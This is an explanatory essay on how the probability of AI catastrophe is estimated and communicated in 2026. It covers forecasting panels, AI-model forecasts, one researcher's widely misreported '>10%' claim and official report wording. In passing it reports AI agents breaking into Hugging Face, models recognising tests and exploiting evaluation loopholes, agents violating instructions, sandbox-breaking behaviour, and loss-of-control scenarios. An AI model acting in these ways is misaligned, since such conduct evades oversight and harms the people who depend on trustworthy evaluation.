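Asking about 24 risks one by one probably raised the Delphi figures too. Even assuming people take practical precautions, the experts gave each risk more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 70%. The right total is lower because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps somebody build a bioweapon would count under two headings. Still, it is hard to believe that most of these experts would have answered anything near 70% if asked a single question about all catastrophic AI harm by 2030. Saeri and colleagues use the figures to rank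 the risks, and the figures are better suited to that than to measuring the overall danger.

LEAP's narrower wording has a drawback too. A question precise enough to score can exclude an event that most people would say it was about. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

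### Who answers

The choice of respondents matters most for estimates of the worst outcomes. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to understand why. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. An average of the two groups could fall almost anywhere between these figures, depending on how many of each were invited.

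On LEAP's question about a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, superforecasters gave 70%, higher than the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. Their doubts are about whether a bad event would lead to the ruin of humanity.

Experts' views also differ with the kind of work they do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field asked 111 experts how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, so their average is imprecise, but the gap is half the length of the scale. One in ten of the people Field e-mailed replied, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer a survey on it. If the mix of respondents changes between two surveys, the average could therefore shift even if no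 one has changed their mind.

A panel that keeps the same members avoids this, which is the main advantage of LEAP. Its disadvantage is that members get tired and cannot answer hundreds of questions every week.

### Four models and a median

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a weekly forecast made by AI models, on 11 September 2026. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the procedure. Each model searches the web, decides what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models'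 probabilities.

| Chance that more than about 10% of humanity dies | AIRO's models, 10 September 2026 | LEAP's experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Because of AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Because of AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Because of AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' and experts' estimates are nearly the same for 2030 but differ by a factor of three for 2050. The questions were similar but not identical, so wording may explain some of the gap.

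The models behind the 6% forecast for 2050 disagreed. Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. With four forecasters, the median is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must have averaged 6%, and neither can have been below 4.5%. Three models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was far below them. If a new model that gave 1.5% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the headline would drop from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%, even though nothing in the world had changed.

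The institute argues that such forecasts deserve trust because one model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. According to Epoch AI, the test takes questions from prediction markets and public databases and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. The result is good evidence that AI models can forecast elections or prices, but weaker evidence that they can forecast AI catastrophe out to 2050, because no person or model has ever been scored on a question like that.

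The four models may also not provide four independent opinions. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 researchers' survey question in its original wording. Their median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. By the usual measure of spread, the researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are probably echoes of what people have written rather than independent judgements. AIRO's models can also look up published estimates while they work. If they do, their weekly forecasts partly repeat other people's, and perhaps their own from the week before.

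Kauk's 10% and AIRO's 12.3% by 2100 are probabilities of different things, so the similar numbers don't confirm each other. Kauk's question had no time limit and included outcomes in which people permanently lose power but nobody dies.

### From 6% to under 5%

The first published change in AIRO's headline came less than two weeks after launch, when the models' estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 fell from 6% to less than 5%. The estimate for 2030 was still just under 0.5%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reported the new figures by 23 September but gives no reason for the fall, which has several possible explanations.

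One explanation is that the world became safer in those two weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate for a catastrophe from any cause, which Harford gives as 8.5%, the same as at launch. That estimate includes AI catastrophes, so good news about AI should have lowered both, unless the models raised their estimates for nuclear war or pandemics by the same amount.

Chance is a simpler explanation. Kauk asked each model the same question five times on one day, and nearly half the variation among single answers came from the same model giving different answers when asked again. Based on Kauk's figures, a single answer is typically about four points from that model's own average, on a question where the average is about 10%. AIRO's models are stronger than most of Kauk's and do research first, so their answers may vary less. But even if they vary only half as much in proportion, a one-point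 move in the median of four would not be unusual. In Kauk's data, averaging five runs instead of using one raised reliability from 0.54 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A change of models would also shift the number. AIRO always uses the highest-scoring models, so its members change when companies release better ones. Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, give higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. After accounting for price, newer models did not give higher estimates. More capable models entering AIRO might therefore slowly push up its headline estimate for reasons that have little to do with events. A new prompt or search tool could also move it in either direction.

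When a company releases a stronger AI model, AIRO gains a new forecaster, and the model's capabilities are also new evidence about the danger. In asteroid forecasting, new software and new observations are separate. If the forecast probability of AI catastrophe rises that week, the change could be a revision, because AI is ahead of schedule, or a correction, because a better forecaster has read the old evidence more accurately. It could also be neither, if the new model just tends to give higher probabilities.

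The institute could separate the effect of news from the effect of changing forecasters by running the retiring model alongside its replacement for a few weeks. Suppose the old group's median was 6.0% last week and is 6.3% this week, after reading about the new release, while the new group's median this week is 7.5%. Of the 1.5-point rise in the headline figure, 0.3 points come from news and 1.2 from the change of forecaster. Statistical offices use the same method when they replace a discontinued product in a price index. This would take little effort because the old models are still available, and the result would fit in one sentence next to the number.

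AIRO already reports how its forecast depends on AI progress, which most published estimates do not. In September the models' median forecast was that the best score on the Epoch index would reach 176 by 10 March 2027. When they instead assumed a higher score, which each model gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, their estimates of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would take the headline estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the best score is above the forecast next spring, readers will know roughly how much to expect the catastrophe estimate to rise.

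### The chance that the argument is wrong

AIRO's models put the chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months at 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Very small probabilities like this have a special weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out for the claim that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance has really calculated its chance if the argument is sound. The argument may not be. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

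P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Ord and colleagues suppose that the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million. The first half adds only one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times the report's estimate. They think a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is generous to the report. They cite an estimate that between one and ten papers in 1,000 would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny of the best ones, and they note that hospitals give the wrong dose for 1–2% of drugs.

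Chapman made the same point about JPL's "zero" in 1998. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into theory, model and calculation. For 1997 XF11, the theory of gravity was sound, but Harris's model was wrong because he mistook a long thin strip for a circle.

Allowing for doubt about one's own argument changes a very small estimate proportionally much more than a moderate one. The sceptics gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. If there is a 5% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and in that case the concerned group's 20% is right, the formula raises their estimate to 0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.1%, about nine times as high. If the concerned group allows a 5% chance that the sceptics are right, its estimate falls from 20% to 19%.

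A sceptic can reply that 0.12% was a considered belief, not the output of an argument, and already allowed for the possibility of being wrong. That is fair if true, but the allowance has to be very small. Anyone who gives 0.12% while treating 20% as the alternative must think the concerned group is at most 0.6% likely to be right, which is a lot of confidence in a dispute among informed people. The formula is a weaker challenge to LEAP's 5% by 2100 or AIRO's 12.3%, because correcting a flaw in either could as easily lower the number as raise it.

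A second, independent argument reduces the problem, because both would have to fail. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, three centres with separate software provided this kind of check. Four AI models provide a weaker one, because they learned from much the same text. Another approach is to build the estimate from explicit models of how the harm would come about, so that others can check each part. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to examine how this could work for advanced AI, and mainly sets out open questions.

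### In place of a telescope

The impact probability of the asteroid 2024 YR4 fell because large telescopes measured its position, and everyone already agreed how a new position would change the number. There are many measurements of AI, but little agreement about how they should change the probability of catastrophe. If optimists and pessimists both say they expected a result, that result alone doesn't resolve their disagreement.

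Conditional forecasts can establish beforehand how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, among other abilities. Tests in 2025 suggested that a model had already matched the team, years before most of the specialists expected it. By their own estimates, the risk without further safeguards had therefore risen about fivefold. The test result is close to a telescope observation, because the test can be run in days and the forecasters had said in advance how a pass would change their estimates.

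The p/q rule can also help catch an estimate that is too low. People whose overall estimate is 0.3% can give at most a 20% chance to a result that would raise it to 1.5%, so anyone who thought such a result likely should have started with a higher estimate. The rule does not apply if the specialists meant 0.3% as the risk with AI as it then was. It would help if forecasters always said whether they meant the overall risk or the risk with current AI.

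Good questions of this kind are hard to find for the largest risks. The 22 people in the two groups that gave 20% and 0.12% spent much of their time looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. They expected one of the best questions they found to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither group had moved much towards the other by the end. Asteroid observers had an answer within weeks, but these two groups expect to learn little more by 2030.

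Harford sees some hope in tracking smaller losses. AIRO's models also forecast AI incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, for example, and people can count those as they happen. If such incidents come more often than forecast, the forecasters have probably underestimated the danger generally. A few years of counting would also give them something like a record of calibration. But small disasters are an uncertain guide to large ones. Some of LEAP's forecasters expect an early disaster to frighten governments into adopting rules that prevent a worse one, so the same event could raise one person's estimate and lower another's.

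## September 2026: one researcher's "more than 10%" becomes world news

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. In seven posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability.

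Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied to Coxon 83 minutes later by the posts' time stamps. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the reply. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said he believed Anthropic was doing its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

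By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached 6 million. Paddo attributes the difference to replies from senior people still inside the companies, who this time said the warning was right. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the public was more ready to listen after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal, which ran 18 minutes before his posts, and all three factors probably helped.

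None of these explanations involves a change in the probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton had been giving similar figures for years. Someone who first saw such a number that week could easily think the danger had just jumped to 10%, even though nobody had announced a revision.

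Several insiders backed Coxon. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, researchers at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate," and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the time called for "extreme caution." On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. It warned that swarms of rogue AI agents might take control of the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they wanted to slow down too, according to *P(doom)* by the programmer Ronacher (2026). The day after his essay appeared, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They differed more on remedies, as Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not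 mean halting training or technical progress.

In Washington, Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "scary as hell," and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, planned a briefing for senators the following week. In Britain, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC she was "shocked," though she thought some of it could be marketing. The Cabinet Office said only that it works closely with companies, including Anthropic, to make models safer, according to a report on GDN Online. Officials had a rule for whom to notify when the asteroid 2024 YR4's chance of impact passed 1%, but no such rule for what to do about a researcher's 10% estimate.

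### What the number rested on

Hubinger presented the figure as his personal opinion and published no calculation with it. He had explained his general worry the previous November in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted under the name evhub (2025). There he called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. In September he again said that the risk from existing models was low. He feared that the technology might soon develop and improve itself to the point of threatening humanity, but did not explain how that would kill everyone.

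He does not appear to have changed the number since, or to have shown how he reached it. Nobody checked it before he posted it, or could have checked it the way Chodas checked Marsden's warning about 1997 XF11, in fifteen minutes with the same data. The closest thing to a second opinion came from forecasting panels, whose estimates were far lower. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 2% chance by 2050 to a lesser disaster, the death of a tenth of humanity.

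Hubinger's colleagues confirmed Coxon's claim that people in the companies think AI could kill everyone, and Coxon, Marks and Benton were in a good position to know. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of the companies, grants this and calls it the most important part of the thread. But a belief can be common among insiders and still be wrong, and these insiders had not formed theirs independently. Hubinger's November essay thanks both Marks and Benton for discussions, so their support is weaker evidence about AI than support from people who had never discussed it with him. It is also unclear how common the belief is. Lambert says a substantial group of employees at the leading companies hold similar views, but is unsure whether they are a majority.

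Marks and Hubinger may not have had the same event in mind. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)," and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcome is similarly bad to extinction. Hubinger's "kill all humans" was clearer, as Lambert acknowledges.

His number was vague in two other ways. "More than 10%" is a lower limit, so someone who believed 60% could truthfully post the same words. "Within the next decade" meant by September 2036 when he posted it, but it would mean by September 2038 if Hubinger repeated it two years later. Anyone tracking his estimate over time would need a fixed date, like the ones the panels use.

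### What happened to it on the way

Coxon wrote about "the end of the decade" and Hubinger about "the next decade." Many readers saw the two posts together, and some writers merged them. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon, dropped "more than" and made the deadline about six years earlier, although the article had the right speaker and period. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a newsletter attacking such figures, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but a few paragraphs later described a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, shows one way the date arose, since it explicitly takes "the end of the decade" to mean 2030. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI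 could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" under the headline and "within the next decade" in the first paragraph.

Other details changed too:

- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, also lost the "more than" and added that the danger applied "without proper safeguards," a condition that was not in Hubinger's post.
- Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee. He still worked at Anthropic, which was the reason people paid attention to him.
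- An Axios summary of Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, referred to "Anthropic's warning," although the company's own statement was about the strength of its safeguards.

These are only examples, so they can't show how common such mistakes were. At least one major outlet did better. CBS News kept "more than 10%" in its headline and attributed it to a researcher. The examples all kept the 10% figure but often lost the date, the speaker or the words that limited the claim.

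The change of date is the most serious. A 10% risk over a little more than four years is much more alarming than a 10% risk over ten. Claims that cover different periods can be compared by assuming the risk is the same every year. If the chance over T years is P, the chance over ten years is then 1 − (1 − P)^(10/T). Hinton once put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years at 10%, which gives 1 − 0.9^(1/2), or about 5%, for a decade.

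| Claim | Event | Period | Chance over ten years at the same yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, as he wrote it | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Hubinger, with the altered date | The same | To the end of 2030 | More than 22% |
| Hinton, 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 5% |
| Hinton, 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years | 3.5–7% |
| Amodei, 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Unknown |

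A constant yearly risk is unrealistic, because the danger presumably depends on when much more capable systems arrive. Still, the table shows that the altered date roughly doubles Hubinger's claim, and that Hinton's estimate, which Axios presented as agreeing with Hubinger's, may be only about half as large over the same period.

The two Hinton figures, which are consistent with each other, come from *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) and from the writer Andrew Doyle, one of the few to give the thirty years. *The Problem* also quotes Hinton in April 2024 putting the "existential threat" at more than 50%. By 12 August 2026, according to Scribner, he had returned to 10–20% when speaking to CNN. Unless each figure comes with the same event and deadline, readers cannot tell whether Hinton became more worried and then less, or was answering different questions.

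### Amodei's 25%

In 2025 Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." That phrase includes no date or definition. Extinction would certainly qualify, but a dictatorship that lasts for centuries or an engineered plague that kills millions might too. His estimate of the chance of extinction could therefore be anything up to 25%.

Writers have since described the outcome in Amodei's estimate differently. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25% under that heading. Ronacher describes the same range as Amodei's probability of "something bad happening," which is too mild. Scribner's "catastrophic outcome" is the closest paraphrase. Axios quoted Amodei's exact words but placed them in a list meant to show that others shared Hubinger's view about extinction, so readers could still misunderstand them.

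Lists of p(doom) values contain other discrepancies of this kind. Shendruk lists Sam Altman at "more than 0%," while *The Economics of p(doom)* includes him among the company heads who mention 10–25%. Roman Yampolskiy is listed at 99.9% by Grey and Segerie and at 99.99% by Scribner. The second figure implies one-tenth the chance of survival that the first does.

### Should he have given a number?

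Many critics thought it was a mistake to post any percentage. The software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public takes "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title as an expert estimate. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID-19 had earlier outbreaks to study, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold accepts that researchers should warn people and explain what could go wrong, but without "a made-up probability." Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says the public is being asked to trust the source instead of the method.

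In Hubinger's defense, he labeled the number as his own opinion with the words "I personally think." Hinton qualifies his estimates much more heavily. He told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess," and told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. But Gold's complaint is about what readers hear, and some evidence supports it. Axios printed Hinton's 10–20% without his caveat that such numbers are wild guesses, and others printed Hubinger's 10% without the "more than."

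Leaving out the number would not have solved this. Coxon gave none, but Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) opened by quoting Coxon as stating flatly that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade," when he had been reporting what other people believed could happen. Marcus's headline likewise responds to a claim that AI is going to kill everyone by 2030, which is stronger than "could."

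The word "could" also hides disagreements. Lambert thinks complete extinction so improbable that it "isn't worth discussing," yet might well accept that it could happen. Hubinger's post made the gap between their views visible. Coxon was making the same point about executives who "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. In the experiments on climate reports, readers took "very unlikely" to mean a much higher probability than the writers intended, so a researcher who avoids numbers may frighten people more than one who says 1%.

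Critics reasonably answer that the number shows how large a disagreement is but not what causes it. Lambert expects AI to speed up AI research, but thinks that human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities will keep the gains well below what people in the companies predict. Readers can examine that argument, but they wouldn't learn it from hearing only that one man says more than 10% and another says nearly zero.

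### Whose guess is better?

Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. She adds that a large survey of AI researchers included a warning that such experts often forecast badly. If this is right, it also counts against confident low estimates, because someone who says that nobody can know the probability cannot also say that it is close to zero.

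The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that decisions about risk cannot wait for better numbers. He points out that risk managers commonly work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. No formal trials could settle which was right before the launch, but the thousandfold gap was worth knowing about, and describing the launch only as "safe" or "risky" would have hidden it.

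The shuttle is an easier case than AI, as Price admits, because the engineers who objected to the launch had designed the part that failed. Hubinger studies the alignment of AI systems, but he can't have the same firsthand knowledge of a superintelligence, because none exists.

Price also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. As a crude comparison, he uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he thinks a risk to the whole species should be lower still. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would far exceed that standard. Axios made a similar comparison, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

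This supports taking the risk seriously more than it supports publishing a personal percentage. If 10%, 1% and 0.01% all call for the same caution, the public doesn't need to know which of them Hubinger believes. The argument is also circular. Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always claim a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. He replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor say those probabilities have no basis, so his reply won't persuade anyone who agrees with them.

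### What is it for?

Harford starts instead by asking what a forecast is meant to achieve. Some forecasts are small talk, some attract attention, and some protect the forecaster. He tells of an astrologer who escaped execution by Louis XI of France by predicting his own death three days before the king's. A forecast is useful when it helps somebody make a decision, and Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) figures does that. He also describes planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast would not have shown them that the demand would be for laptops and game consoles.

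Yet Harford also explains why the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for numbers. Their predictions were too vague to be proved wrong, so nobody held the experts to account. Tetlock made them state a measurable event and a deadline, then waited to see whether it happened. As Harford says, waiting doesn't work well when the event is everyone's death, so forecasters now also ask about smaller disasters.

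Other critics suspect a commercial purpose. The posts came weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Marcus believes that talk of extinction has attracted investors and so made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon left before any of his shares vested, so he at least had nothing to gain from a higher share price. Hall, who suspected marketing, also said she would plead with investors to stay away, so if the posts were an advertisement, they were a risky one. A commercial motive would justify checking the claim but not concluding that it is false.

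In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), the engineer Bryan Cantrill made the most severe comparison. He recalls a night at university when he and his friends told a room full of students that a computer virus was spreading through their machines. Students screamed, pulled out cables and ran, and the pranksters could not undo the panic. The story is a fair warning about how fear spreads, but Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger and Coxon believe what they said.

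Frightened readers also need to know what they can do. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not told them, and the Torino Scale doesn't either. Coxon ended by asking his former colleagues whether to carry on or to call for different conditions, which gave most of the people behind his 169 million views nothing to do.

Two months later Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's posts, gave numbers in a form that meets several of these objections. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 1 in 3 chance that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He described a scenario in which this happens and said the companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can keep their models and secrets from being stolen. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul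 Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a second figure, a 50% chance of disaster if the companies go as fast as they can.

These are personal judgements, and Christiano has no more data about extinction than Hubinger. But the first judgement has a deadline, so unless the companies slow down, people will have some idea by November 2027 whether such systems exist. The condition matters as much as the number, because anyone who repeats the 50% without "if we press ahead" turns an argument for slowing down into an unconditional prediction of catastrophe.

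The mathematician Timothy Gowers has tried to begin with the arguments. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, published on 16 October, Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be. He had long relied on what he calls layer-1 arguments, the objections that occur to people when they first think about a subject. One was that an AI would need to want to kill us, and it was not clear that AI has wants. Such objections have standard replies, which have replies of their own. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to press any particular position on them, but he hopes that readers who dismiss the risk will at least find out what the next layer is.

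He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million, or a thousandth of the people alive. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 10% to 9.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so he can decide the work is worth doing without settling on a p(doom), though he still has to guess how much the mathematicians would lower the risk.

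## Official wording and proposed warning scales for AI

Hubinger and Christiano each give their estimates as percentages, but the scientists who advise governments on AI have so far described the danger of losing control of it in words. A few researchers have proposed scales that would express this danger in colours or levels, as the Torino Scale does for asteroids.

### "Varies greatly"

The International AI Safety Report, which world leaders requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, is the closest AI equivalent to the climate panel's assessments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers.

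*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the second edition, has a section on *loss of control*, defined as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. According to the report, expert opinion on the likelihood of such scenarios "varies greatly." Some experts find them implausible, while others think them likely enough to merit attention given how severe they would be.

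This wording describes opinion fairly but gives no range of probabilities. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% could belong to either group. "Likely enough to merit attention" also depends on what is at stake, since most people would think a 0.1% chance of extinction merits attention.

Bengio and colleagues explain more about why experts disagree. They argue that loss of control requires AI systems that are able to undermine human control, that tend to use that ability, and that are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Carlsmith put a probability on each step of a similar chain, but Bengio and colleagues don't. Multiplying such probabilities shows how opinions can end up so far apart. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 12.5% chance that all three hold. Someone who gives each a 25%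 chance gets 1.6%, which is about eight times lower.

They are much more definite about the present: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks." AI agents lost track of long tasks, could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and usually failed or got caught when they misbehaved in laboratory tests. This judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025.

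### What changed between editions

The first edition, in January 2025, described opinion differently. The Guardian's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes it as listing people who consider loss of control implausible, people who "consider it likely to occur," and people who see a modest likelihood that warrants attention. The 2026 edition no longer has a separate phrase for people who think it likely. This may reflect a change in opinion or only a shortened sentence.

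The definition of loss of control changed too. The 2025 edition described AI systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control." Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this did not address cases in which people could regain control but only with great difficulty and expense. The 2026 section on loss of control includes such cases, although that edition's summary keeps the old phrase. As with p(doom), widening the definition is enough to raise the probability.

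The International AI Safety Report 2026 is more careful about evidence. Each risk section includes a note on what has changed since January 2025, and a list at the front collects the main developments. For loss of control, the change was that models had become better at telling a test from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations. AI agents could also reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year."

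Two shorter updates came out between the editions, on 15 October and 25 November 2025, because the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The second update covers new developments in managing the risks (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025).

A reader can follow the evidence from one edition to the next, which few published values of p(doom) allow, but can't tell how that evidence affects the likelihood of catastrophe. Someone who reads both editions learns that models now recognise tests and that experts still disagree, but not whether the finding about tests changed any expert's mind. By contrast, when astronomers announced a new observation of the asteroid 2024 YR4, they also announced the new impact probability.

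### "May" and "do not wait"

The United Nations (UN) General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries, and Bengio is one of its two chairs. In July 2026 it published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes." It did not attach a date or death toll to the phrase, and "may" is true of any probability above zero.

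The panel also wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that cases where they do are accumulating. This too is compatible with almost any probability of catastrophe, but it is more useful because people can count violations and later report whether they have become more common.

At the United Nations launch, a panel member told reporters that the group had written the report in about a month and a half and that its numbers, which ran through May, already felt old. The panel's first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Some estimates had changed since February, when Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubled every seven months on average. The panel cited a study that put the doubling time at four to seven months.

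The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so the call to act came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Ministers who wrote forewords to the International AI Safety Report used milder language. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw acknowledged that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks."

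Keeping the assessment apart from the call to act lets the scientists later lower their estimate without also having to take back a demand. But "do not wait" is as hard to update as "may," because Guterres could have said it just as reasonably whether the probability was 0.1% or 20%.

### "Low"

Companies also rate the risks of their own models in words. In November 2026 Anthropic rated its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low risk for unsafe high-stakes behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A year earlier, in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it had called the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible.

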